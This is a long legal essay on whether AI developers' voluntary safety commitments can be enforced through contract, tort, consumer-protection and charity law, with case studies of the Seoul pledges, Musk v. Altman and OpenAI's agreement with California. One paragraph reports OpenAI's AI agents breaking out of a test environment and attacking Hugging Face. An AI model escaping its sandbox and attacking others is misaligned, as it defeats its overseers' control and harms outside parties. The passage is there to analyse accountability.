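# The legal enforceability of private AI safety commitments through contract, standards, insurance and liability

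## What does it take for a safety promise to bind?

AI safety commitments are statements by companies that they will or will not do something for the sake of safety, such as test a model for dangerous abilities before release or guard its files against theft. Most come from developers, the companies that train AI models, but some come from deployers, the companies and public bodies that use a model in their own products, services or work. Companies made most of the early commitments without any law requiring them. A company that breaks a commitment may lose only some goodwill, or it may face a lawsuit, a fine or a court order, depending on the form of the promise, who received it, and which country's law applies (in the US, often which state's).

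### Five kinds of commitment

The most familiar kind of safety promise is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what safeguards it will apply. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, issued its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and has revised it repeatedly. The latest version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026), took effect on 8 July 2026. No customer or government had to agree to the revisions. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) called the policy "the voluntary framework we use to mitigate catastrophic risks from AI systems".

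Companies also make pledges to governments. In July 2023 seven US companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made the Biden administration the eight commitments set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They promised to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find faults (red-teaming), to share information about risks, and to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and allow anyone who has them to run it. They also promised to reward people who report flaws, make AI-generated audio and images recognisable, and publish reports on what their models can and cannot do. The last two commitments were to research societal risks and to apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies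 from North America, Asia, Europe and the Middle East agreed to a separate set of Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced.

A private standard is a written specification of good practice from a body that is not a legislature or regulator. ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards organisations published in December 2023, describes how an organisation should manage its AI work, including who is responsible, how to assess risks, what records to keep and how to correct mistakes. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that does not regulate AI companies, publishes the AI Risk Management Framework, which gives voluntary guidance on finding, measuring and reducing risks. Neither document obliges a company to do anything until the company adopts it or a customer, court or legislature holds the company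 to it.

An outsider can vouch for a company by certifying it. In January 2025, Anthropic announced that an accredited auditor had certified its AI management system under ISO/IEC 42001. Such a certificate covers how a company organises its work and does not establish that any particular model is safe.

Finally, contract terms are part of an agreement between two parties. Meta's licence for its Llama models requires anyone who uses them to follow an acceptable-use policy, which lists prohibited uses such as weapons development. Here the user makes a promise to the developer. A developer can also make promises to a customer, such as to cover the customer's legal costs.

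The same practice can appear in several of these forms, and courts would treat them very differently. A developer may, for example, describe its red-teaming in its framework, pledge it to a government, carry it out as a standard prescribes and guarantee it to a customer.

### Who owes what to whom

Suppose a developer assures a hospital in writing that it has tested a medical chatbot for dangerous advice. The developer skipped the tests, and the chatbot's advice injures a patient. Four bodies of law affect what happens next.

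Contract law concerns the hospital. A contract is an agreement that courts will enforce, and the parties owe each other duties because they agreed to them. In US and English law, each side normally has to give something in exchange (called consideration), so a bare announcement is usually not a contract. Outsiders cannot enforce the agreement unless they are third-party beneficiaries, people it was meant to benefit. The usual remedy is enough money to put the injured party where it would have been if the promise had been kept, though courts occasionally order the promised act itself.

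The patient has no contract with the developer and would turn to tort, the law of civil wrongs, which imposes duties whether or not anyone promised anything. In a negligence claim, the patient must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the injury. Product liability covers harm from a defective product, in some cases without proof of fault. Tort protects strangers, which contract rarely does, but it generally requires an injury. If the chatbot's advice had happened to be sound, the patient would have had no claim over the skipped tests. Voluntary promises can still matter in tort because courts often judge reasonable care by what comparable companies do. Wildeford points out in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that a practice that began as a pledge can therefore end up as evidence in a negligence suit.

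Consumer-protection law prohibits companies from misleading buyers, including about testing they may have no duty to disclose. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general bring most of these cases, and some state laws also let private parties sue. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* warned that a signatory that ignored the commitments might face an FTC deception case, even though the commitments had no enforcement mechanism.

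Under regulatory law, the last of the four, a legislature or agency imposes duties that companies owe, in effect, to the state. A regulator investigates and seeks penalties, and the injured patient often cannot sue under the statute unless the legislature provided for it. California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, is an example.

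### Four conditions

Across all these bodies of law, a safety commitment constrains a company only if four conditions hold. The commitment must contain an obligation definite enough for a judge to tell whether the company has kept it. Someone must have standing, the right to bring that particular claim to court. That person must be able to detect and prove a breach. And the remedy must be large or intrusive enough to matter to the company.

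Political theorists use a similar test. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, applied an account of accountability with three requirements: outsiders can observe the conduct, a competent body can demand a justification, and that body can impose consequences. These correspond fairly closely to proof, standing and remedy. The legal test also requires a definite obligation, which matters a lot for AI pledges.

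Simple arithmetic shows how the conditions interact. Let G be what a company gains by breaking a promise, L what it loses if a court or regulator holds it responsible, and p the probability that this happens. A company that cares only about money keeps the promise when

p × L > G.

Vague wording, a missing claimant and hidden evidence all lower p, the chance that a breach ends in a judgment, while a weak remedy lowers L, the size of that judgment. If delaying a model would cost a developer $500 million, and one breach in ten ends in a judgment, the judgment has to exceed $5 billion before breaking the promise is expected to cost more than keeping it. If nobody has standing to sue, p is zero and the size of L makes no difference. Companies also have reasons outside the law to keep their promises, such as concern for their staff, customers and reputation, so they keep some promises that the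 formula implies they would break.

### One Seoul pledge, tested

In the strongest sentence of the Seoul commitments, the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below certain thresholds. The sentence is in paragraph IV, which AGORA's archived copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), gives in full.

That commitment is about as definite as each company's own framework makes it. Under paragraph II each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and under paragraph IV it assesses for itself whether the remaining risk falls below them. The signatories also reserved the right to change their approaches, provided that they explain the changes publicly. They did agree, though, that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, and they agreed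 to give specific examples of intolerable risk. They also promised to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025. An undated count in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models) covers 20 signatories, including four that joined after Seoul. Twelve had published a framework, six had not, and IBM and Samsung had published something narrower. A signatory without a framework has missed the deadline, but it can hardly breach paragraph IV because it has no threshold to cross.

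Standing to sue is a bigger problem. The text doesn't record either government giving anything in return, and the companies described their undertakings as voluntary, so an ordinary contract claim looks hopeless. No clause appoints a body to hear complaints, and the people whom a reckless release would endanger are not parties. Whether they could still sue on a published promise is a question of promise law that takes longer to answer.

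The test results that would serve as proof are held by the company. Paragraph VII commits the signatories to transparency but lets them withhold information whose release would increase risk or would expose commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. An earlier promise suggests how much proof depends on outside access. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, citing Politico, reported that three of them had not given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access by late April 2024. That lapse was visible because a public body was expecting access. If a company quietly misjudged its own threshold, outsiders would have no similar way to notice.

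The Seoul commitments specify no remedy for a breach. Even if a claimant reached court, damages would be a poor remedy, because the pledge is meant to prevent harm before it happens. The natural remedy would be an order to stop deployment.

Anthropic, a Seoul signatory, had made a promise much like paragraph IV in its own framework, committing to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, calls version 3.0, of February 2026, the framework's most significant revision so far. Firstpost reported that this version dropped the pause. Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely regarded this as a broken commitment. One could also read it as the kind of publicly explained change that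 the Seoul text allows. The Seoul commitments give nobody the authority to decide which reading is right, whereas under a contract the other party could have refused the change or taken the dispute to a judge.

### How companies behaved when nothing was enforceable

Unenforceable promises may still be worth something, because companies might keep them anyway. The White House commitments offer the best evidence on whether they do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signatories on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024.

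They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the wording of the pledge. The commitment on societal risks, for example, became four questions about whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy, and protects children. To earn the point on trust and safety teams, a company had to identify such a team and show in its documents that it had adequate resources or authority. Two of the authors separately scored every company on every indicator, 480 judgments in all, and backed each with a source and a quotation. They agreed on 363, about 76%. All four authors settled the rest by discussion.

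The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83% (25 of the 30 indicators), followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple scored lowest, with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Both groups had had more than 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices were closer to the commitments. If they are right, the scores partly reflect what companies would have done without any pledge. Every company earned the point for reporting its models' capabilities, which also helps to market the models.

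Protection of model weights produced the lowest scores. The paper's abstract reports an average of 17%, with 11 companies at zero, while its results table reports 23%, with ten at zero. The difference is due entirely to Palantir, which has zero in the abstract's figures and full marks in the table. On either figure, most of the companies that had promised to guard their weights published nothing to show that they did. Marking AI-generated content had the highest average, 92%, but this overstates the signatories' performance because companies that make no audio or image models received the points automatically. The eight that do make them still did well, with an average of 84%.

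A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, which does not establish a breach. Only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything, and a company may have sound reasons not to disclose how it guards its weights. Secrecy is harder to justify for rewards to outsiders who report flaws, where the average score was 34%, because people must know about a reward scheme for it to attract reports. The scoring was also lenient in places. Meta's partnerships with child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

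The study's limits are nearly as informative to a lawyer as its scores. Two readers using the same rubric disagreed on a quarter of the judgments, and Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the commitments' vague wording. Even after reading hundreds of documents, they often could not tell whether a promise had been kept. A litigant can demand internal records that researchers never see, but normally only after a court has let the case go forward, which requires standing and a definite obligation.

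### Which pledges still stand

The White House signatories intended their commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. President Trump's administration rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but Wang and colleagues note that nobody undid the commitments. It is unclear whether a state statute such as SB 53 would count as the regulation that ends them. Their scope also changed between signings. The July text covered only models more powerful than the industry's best, so a company behind the leaders could release its strongest model yet without the commitments applying to it. In September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) instead compared a company's new models with that company's own best.

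Binding law now covers parts of the Seoul commitments. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the pledge and said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany it. When METR (2025) set out in November 2025 what a safety framework should contain, it could derive many of the items from SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. South Korea, the summit's co-host, has had a binding AI law since 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*.

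Companies have withdrawn other promises. Wildeford recounts that Google pledged in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, then withdrew the pledge in early 2025, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape.

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. It calls for internal controls on models' capabilities and behaviour, independent audits, and a board-level committee to review progress (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump called it "morally binding" and said that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Independent audits could make a breach easier to detect than under the 2023 commitments. But the White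 House announced no enforcement mechanism, so an auditor who found a breach would have no obvious authority to report it to.

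## Can anyone sue a developer for breaking its published safety promises?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits the company to stop developing a model once it judges that the model has reached "critical" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI research. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had to apply that commitment to a model called Astra. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of advocates that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, the company paused some training and evaluation work as Astra approached critical capability in cybersecurity. It then designated Astra as critical without first adding safeguards for critical models to the framework, although it had said it would update the framework before any model reached that level. On 28 August it restarted its largest training run. Whether OpenAI kept its promise is debatable, because it had also announced new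 safeguards and slowed its training in the meantime, but almost nobody could bring that dispute to court.

### The promise as a contract

A contract starts with an offer, a proposal that a reasonable person would understand they could accept to make a bargain. Companies can make offers to the whole world. In *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company*, which the English Court of Appeal decided in 1892, a company had advertised £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using its smoke ball as directed. Louisa Carlill used one, caught influenza and won the money. Readers of the advertisement could accept the offer by using the smoke ball as directed. OpenAI doesn't ask readers of its commitment to do anything, so a member of the public has nothing to accept.

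US courts have been sceptical of similar claims about corporate policies. Northwest Airlines gave passengers' records to NASA for security research, and passengers sued, claiming that this breached the privacy policy on its website. A federal court in Minnesota dismissed the contract claim in 2004, holding that the policy was not an offer and noting that the passengers had not alleged that they had read it. Such claims do better when the policy is part of the terms that a customer agreed to.

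The next obstacle is consideration, the requirement that a promise be given in exchange for something. A business that pays OpenAI for access to its models gets that access in exchange. Unless its agreement incorporates the framework, the fee doesn't also buy a promise to stop training. Many commercial agreements also exclude any promise made elsewhere. Abolishing the consideration requirement wouldn't save the claim. German law has no such requirement, but it still generally requires two parties to agree before one owes the other anything. Public offers of a reward are an exception, but a safety framework doesn't offer a reward.

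Some safety promises are definite enough for a court to apply. OpenAI has a lot of room because it decides for itself whether a model is critical, but Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a more precise promise. In August 2025, xAI published a rule that it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test, and argued that the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. A judge could easily decide that dispute if someone had the right to sue.

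Vague wording does not necessarily make a promise unenforceable. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it classified the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, which on some readings of its framework required safeguards against the model acting against its developers' intentions. OpenAI said the wording was "ambiguous" and that those safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods. The outside critics Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler thought the wording was clear. Courts regularly settle such disagreements, and often interpret an unclear term against the party that drafted it, but only when the term is part of a contract.

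Finally, the developer must appear to intend a legal commitment. Courts judge this from the developer's words and their context, and don't need evidence of what executives privately thought. This is hard to show when a company calls its framework voluntary, as Anthropic does.

The same promise would bind a developer that made it to a paying customer in the right form. Suppose a hospital's contract barred the developer from supplying a new version of its chatbot until that version had scored above 95% on a named test run by a named laboratory, and the developer couldn't change the clause without the hospital's written consent. The hospital could then refuse the new version, claim its losses or perhaps get a court order. But the clause wouldn't stop the developer from training the model or selling it to everyone else.

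### Relying on the promise

Promissory estoppel allows a US court to enforce some promises without consideration. The claimant must show a clear promise, reasonable reliance that the company should have expected, and a loss that it would be unjust to leave uncompensated. English courts mostly allow the doctrine only as a defence.

Most people whom a dangerous model might harm have not read the developer's safety framework or changed their plans because of it, so they have not relied on its promises. An engineer who turned down a better-paid job to join a developer because it had promised to pause dangerous work would have a stronger case. The developer would answer that it had always reserved the right to revise its policy, so the engineer could reasonably expect it to follow the current version but not to keep that version unchanged. Even if the engineer won, the court might award only the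 lost salary, since courts can limit the remedy to losses caused by the reliance, and the developer could continue the training run.

A promise made to a particular person can support a claim where a general policy would not. In *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), Cecilia Barnes's former boyfriend had posted fake profiles of her, and a Yahoo executive had told her by telephone that the company would deal with them. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that online platforms' immunity under US law did not bar a claim based on that promise. It added that a general monitoring policy would not have been enough, and that Yahoo could have avoided liability by disclaiming any intention to be bound. A safety framework resembles the monitoring policy. An executive's assurance to a worried customer that a particular model would not ship before a particular test was complete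 would be closer to the promise Yahoo made to Barnes.

### Borrowing someone else's contract

A third-party beneficiary claim avoids some of these problems because it relies on a contract that other people have already made. Developers have contracts with customers, cloud providers and testing firms, and some of those contracts may contain safety terms. An outsider still has to show that the contract was meant to benefit people like them.

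In *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019), the California Supreme Court held that an outsider can sue over a breach of contract only if the outsider would in fact benefit from the contract, the parties were motivated in part by providing that benefit, and allowing the suit would fit the contract's objectives and the parties' reasonable expectations. Under this test, an employee could not sue her employer's payroll company, even though its work determined her pay. Someone injured by an AI model would probably fail for a similar reason, because a cloud provider that insists on safety testing is usually trying to protect itself, even though the testing may well reduce the risk to the public.

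California's courts have also been cautious about letting members of the public enforce a company's contract with a government, although such a claim looks more promising because governments act for the public. In *Martinez v. Socoma Companies* (1974), businesses had taken federal money and agreed to provide jobs for unemployed residents of East Los Angeles. When the jobs didn't materialise, the state's Supreme Court held that the residents could not sue, because the government had made the agreement to pursue a public programme and had kept the power to enforce it.

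Clear drafting would solve this. A clause could say that anyone injured by a model released without the promised tests may enforce the testing requirement. A developer has reason to refuse such a clause, because it could not know in advance how many people could sue.

### Changing the promise

Suppose a claimant got past all of that. The developer might still be free to withdraw the promise.

Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause from version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, partly but not only because of competition. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's models lacked dangerous capabilities. Karnofsky did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments under that pressure.

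OpenAI weakened its legal exposure without withdrawing its original promises. It last updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and in May 2026 it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. Not For Private Gain's comparison shows how much OpenAI left out of the newer document:

| Subject | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
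|---|---|---|
| Critical capability | OpenAI stops further development | No equivalent commitment |
| Outside testing | OpenAI works with third parties on evaluations and on testing safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Safety Advisory Group | Responsible for judging whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether safeguards suffice | No equivalent responsibility |
| Models in use only inside OpenAI | Applies | Mostly does not apply |

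Anthropic had made a similar split shortly before SB 53 took effect. It published a Frontier Compliance Framework for the statute, which, by Gallagher's account, defined tiers of risk but attached no binding safeguards to them. The more ambitious promises stayed in the voluntary policy. (SB 53 has its own rules on changing a framework, which matter for the documents written to satisfy it.)

Contract law would have given an objector little help with any of these changes. The best analogy is probably *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000). Pacific Bell told its managers in 1986 that it would protect their jobs through retraining and reassignment, so long as no change materially affected its business plan. It ended the policy in 1992. The California Supreme Court allowed this, even assuming the policy was a contract, because the policy had no fixed duration and the company had kept it for a reasonable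 time, given reasonable notice and not taken away benefits that managers had already earned. A developer that publishes a revision and applies it only to future models would have a similar defence. An engineer who joined Anthropic because of its commitment to pause would therefore have struggled to prevent version 3.0.

If a framework were a contract, a developer could not escape liability for breaking it by amending it afterwards. A promise would also be harder to abandon if it had a fixed term or if the developer needed someone else's consent to change it, but frameworks usually have neither feature.

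### Musk's case against OpenAI

The main court test of an AI developer's founding promises is *Musk v. Altman*, which Elon Musk brought against OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and others. Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it about $38 million. The founders had agreed that safety should be "a first-class requirement", but Musk did not base his case on that. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reported that he claimed to have made his gifts on the terms that OpenAI would be open source and would remain a nonprofit.

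Musk first sued for breach of contract in 2024, but there was no written contract (Fortune, 2025). At a hearing in February 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said Musk had given "just a lot of money" to invest "on a handshake" (Fortune, 2025). Musk's lawyer replied that the relationship with Altman had been "built on trust". The following month, the judge refused to block OpenAI's conversion while the case continued. Courthouse News reported that she had found a series of emails but no contract or gift document with terms, and Firstpost that she considered it "debatable" whether Musk's emails and social media posts amounted to a contract or a charitable trust. In October 2025, when the court made Musk choose between overlapping claims, he dropped his implied contract claim in favour of one for unjust enrichment, which seeks to recover a benefit that the defendant has unfairly kept.

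That left charity law at the centre of the case. A charitable trust exists when someone gives property intending the recipient to use it for a charitable purpose. The recipient must then use it for that purpose, even without an ordinary contract. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported that in March 2025 the judge called whether a trust existed a "toss-up". Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported OpenAI's argument that the donations were not specific enough to create one.

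OpenAI also argued that Musk had no standing. California traditionally left its attorney general to enforce charitable trusts, and Musk's lawyers had tried to bring in Attorney General Rob Bonta as a plaintiff. When he didn't respond, they named him as a defendant, according to a footnote in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). In January 2026, however, the judge held that a donor could sue. Her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* relied on a 1964 California Supreme Court decision that had opened such suits to people with a "sufficient special interest" in a trust, and on a 2005 case in which a donor sued over a professorship it had funded at UCLA. Musk had sent much of his money through intermediaries, but he still had standing.

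The order also shows how much evidence beyond a developer's public statements a claimant can get once a case survives. In September 2017 Musk threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to the nonprofit, and Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about that structure. Lawyers later obtained the private notes of Greg Brockman, another co-founder, who wrote in November 2017 that if they adopted a for-profit form three months later, "then it was a lie".

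On 18 May 2026, a nine-person jury found that Musk had sued too late, Fortune (2026) reported. The jury was advisory, but the judge accepted its finding, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She dismissed the claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The American Bazaar lists the cut-off dates as 5 August 2021, 5 August 2022 and 14 November 2021, depending on the claim. OpenAI had announced a for-profit subsidiary in March 2019, and Musk had publicly complained in September 2020 that Microsoft had essentially "captured" the company. He did not file the federal suit until August 2024.

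Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit. The Decoder (2026) noted that the jurors answered only the questions about time limits, so neither they nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise. The result is still a warning for anyone who wants to enforce a commitment that a company abandons gradually. They may be unable to prove a breach at the first sign of change, and may miss the deadline to sue if they wait until the breach is obvious.

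The ruling on donors is useful to only a few future claimants. It is one trial judge's reading of California law, and it applies to people who gave property to a charity for a particular purpose, which Google's users and Anthropic's investors have not done. Even donors are in an uncertain position without a written agreement. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a law professor at Delaware Law School, told Fortune (2025) that a donor without a binding contract could no more stop a nonprofit's conversion than a parent could choose a grown child's career. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* concluded that the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to police nonprofits.

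### What the attorneys general obtained

State law already made the attorneys general of California and Delaware supervisors of OpenAI's charitable assets, so they didn't need to prove that they had given it anything. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". The two attorneys general also had bargaining power, because OpenAI wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and either of them could have gone to court to oppose the plan. In October 2025 both agreed not to object, subject to conditions.

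The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, contains the most concrete safety terms:

- On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests (paragraph 8).
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit, and a contract between the nonprofit and the company must give it an effective right of approval over the company's safety and security actions (paragraph 9).
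- The committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it (paragraph 11).
- The committee's chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, and may observe all of the company's board meetings (paragraph 10).

OpenAI also agreed to "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others", a promise so loose that almost any measure might satisfy it. It must publish a report on its mission at least once a year and make its senior staff available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.

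The memorandum is far easier to enforce than a safety framework because it has two named parties and a clear exchange. Disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the attorney general's written consent. The memorandum does not set a fine for a breach, and damages would be hard to calculate, so the attorney general would probably ask a judge to order OpenAI to comply. He could also argue that his promise not to object had lapsed, since it depended on OpenAI's information being accurate. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reports that both attorneys general reserved the right to go to court. But a judge might well hesitate to take the drastic step of unwinding a restructuring after investors have relied on it.

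The memorandum also has gaps. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or of the company's mission, but the attorney general gets no express veto. Paragraph 25 excludes any understanding not written into the memorandum, and the Preparedness Framework, which contains OpenAI's risk thresholds, isn't in it. OpenAI can therefore rewrite those thresholds without breaching the agreement, though the committee could still block a release it considered unsafe. Members of the public probably can't enforce the terms, for the same reason the claimants in *Martinez* lost.

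There is some evidence that the committee uses its powers. Not For Private Gain quotes the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, who testified at Musk's trial that it had formally asked for models to be delayed twice and had caused other delays by requesting more information. OpenAI also met the requirement to appoint another director who serves only on the nonprofit's board. It appointed the safety researcher Paul Christiano in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year.

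Compliance with the most important term, the rule that directors consider only the mission, is much harder to judge. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain calls the company "potentially noncompliant" with the rule because staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation weeks earlier and had not stopped it. That is evidence of a bad decision, but it doesn't show what the directors considered or whether the question reached them. The contract that gives the committee its approval right is also secret. The attorney general can demand such records, and in November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the attack for unfair competition and public nuisance (California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*).

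### Who can sue on a company's charter

OpenAI wrote the mission-only rule into its certificate of incorporation, the founding document that governs a Delaware company. This makes the promise harder to change than one on a web page, but it doesn't give the public a right to enforce the promise.

Delaware requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. In a 2025 letter opposing an earlier version of OpenAI's restructuring, Not For Private Gain objected that such directors would have no duty to put the mission first. The attorneys general addressed part of that objection, and OpenAI's directors must now put the mission first on safety and security. On everything else, directors still follow the balancing rule, which gives them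 wide discretion.

The statute also provides that directors owe no duty to members of the public merely because those people have an interest in the stated benefit. Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company's shares can sue over the balancing duty. At the $730 billion valuation Gallagher gives for OpenAI, 2% would be worth roughly $14.6 billion. Few people with that much at stake would sue to make the company more cautious. The same restriction applies to Anthropic, which is also a Delaware public benefit corporation. It is less clear whether the restriction covers a suit over OpenAI's mission-only rule, because OpenAI based that rule on a different part of Delaware's corporation law.

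OpenAI's nonprofit is in a stronger position than other shareholders because it can remove the company's directors without going to court. But nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, so most of them would be disciplining their own board.

A stock market listing would let more shareholders sue. For listed companies, Delaware lowers the ownership requirement to 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. If OpenAI goes public, a fund with $2 million of its shares could bring a claim that today requires a stake worth billions.

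## When does a broken or false safety claim count as deception?

The public can't enforce a developer's corporate charter, and hardly anyone has a contract that includes the developer's safety framework. Deception law avoids both problems because it applies without any agreement. A company that misleads the public in the course of business can be liable even if it received nothing in return for its statement and never meant to be bound by it. Government officials who sue generally don't need to show that a customer relied on the statement.

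A deception claim requires a misleading statement, and a broken promise isn't always one. Suppose a developer announces in January that an outside laboratory will test its next model, then releases the model in June without the test. If the developer never intended to hire the laboratory, the announcement was false from the start. If it dropped the plan in April but left the announcement on its website, it misled people who read it after that. If it replaced the announcement in April with a notice that there would be no outside test, it broke its promise but probably didn't deceive anyone who bought the model in June.

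### The Federal Trade Commission's test

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under the policy statement that the FTC issued in 1983, deception has three elements:

- a representation, omission or practice
- that is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably in the circumstances
- and that is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do.

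The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive or that anyone lost money. It presumes that express claims are material, as are claims that significantly involve health or safety. A developer might argue that "safety" here means the buyer's own safety. A hospital would care whether a developer had tested a chatbot for dangerous medical advice, but someone who pays for help with spreadsheets may not care how the same developer isolates its experimental models, even if the isolation matters far more to the public.

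Privacy policies are the best precedent for safety frameworks. The FTC began to bring cases over them in the late 1990s, when most US companies had no legal duty to publish one. In 2001 an employee of the drug company Eli Lilly revealed the email addresses of 669 people who had signed up for reminders about their medication. Although the disclosure was accidental, the FTC alleged that Lilly's privacy assurances were deceptive, because they implied that Lilly had taken appropriate steps to protect the information when it had not properly trained or supervised the employee. A developer that advertises secure testing could face the same argument after an accident.

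The FTC has also limited how companies can change a policy. Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme, promised not to share customers' information, then rewrote its policy and rented out information it had collected under the old one. In 2004 the FTC alleged that applying the new policy to old data was an unfair practice. The case is less useful against a developer that revises its framework for future models, since the developer hasn't taken anything from the public under the earlier version.

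The FTC's remedies are weak at first but can become severe. It usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ended its practice of going straight to court to recover consumers' money under one part of the Act. Most cases end in a settlement order, which often lasts 20 years, and a company that violates one risks fines. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle allegations that it had violated the order. Private citizens cannot sue under Section 5, so enforcement depends on the FTC's priorities.

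The FTC's enforcement priorities have moved away from broad theories about AI. In December 2025 it set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake customer reviews, partly because it thought the order burdened innovation. But under the same leadership it has pursued false claims about what AI products can do. In 2025 it finalised an order against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing found 53% accuracy on general writing. A developer that invented a safety test score would be making much the same kind of claim as Workado. It is far less certain that the FTC would pursue a broken promise to pause training.

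### California's three routes

State laws matter more while the FTC is cautious. California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) is the most important for AI because many leading developers are based there. It prohibits three kinds of business practice, and a plaintiff needs to prove only one.

A practice is unlawful under the UCL if it violates some other law. Courts have allowed UCL claims based on such a violation even where the other law gives the plaintiff no right to sue, unless the legislature ruled this out. A company's own safety framework isn't a law, so breaking it is not unlawful in this sense.

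A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive members of the public. The plaintiff doesn't have to prove the elements of ordinary fraud, such as an intention to deceive. This is the natural ground for suing over a false safety claim.

Unfair practices are harder to define. In consumer cases, some California courts weigh the harm to the victims against the company's reasons for its conduct, while others require the conduct to violate a policy found in an existing law. Under the first approach, a judge could find dangerous testing unfair even if the company had said nothing about it.

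### Claims a court can test

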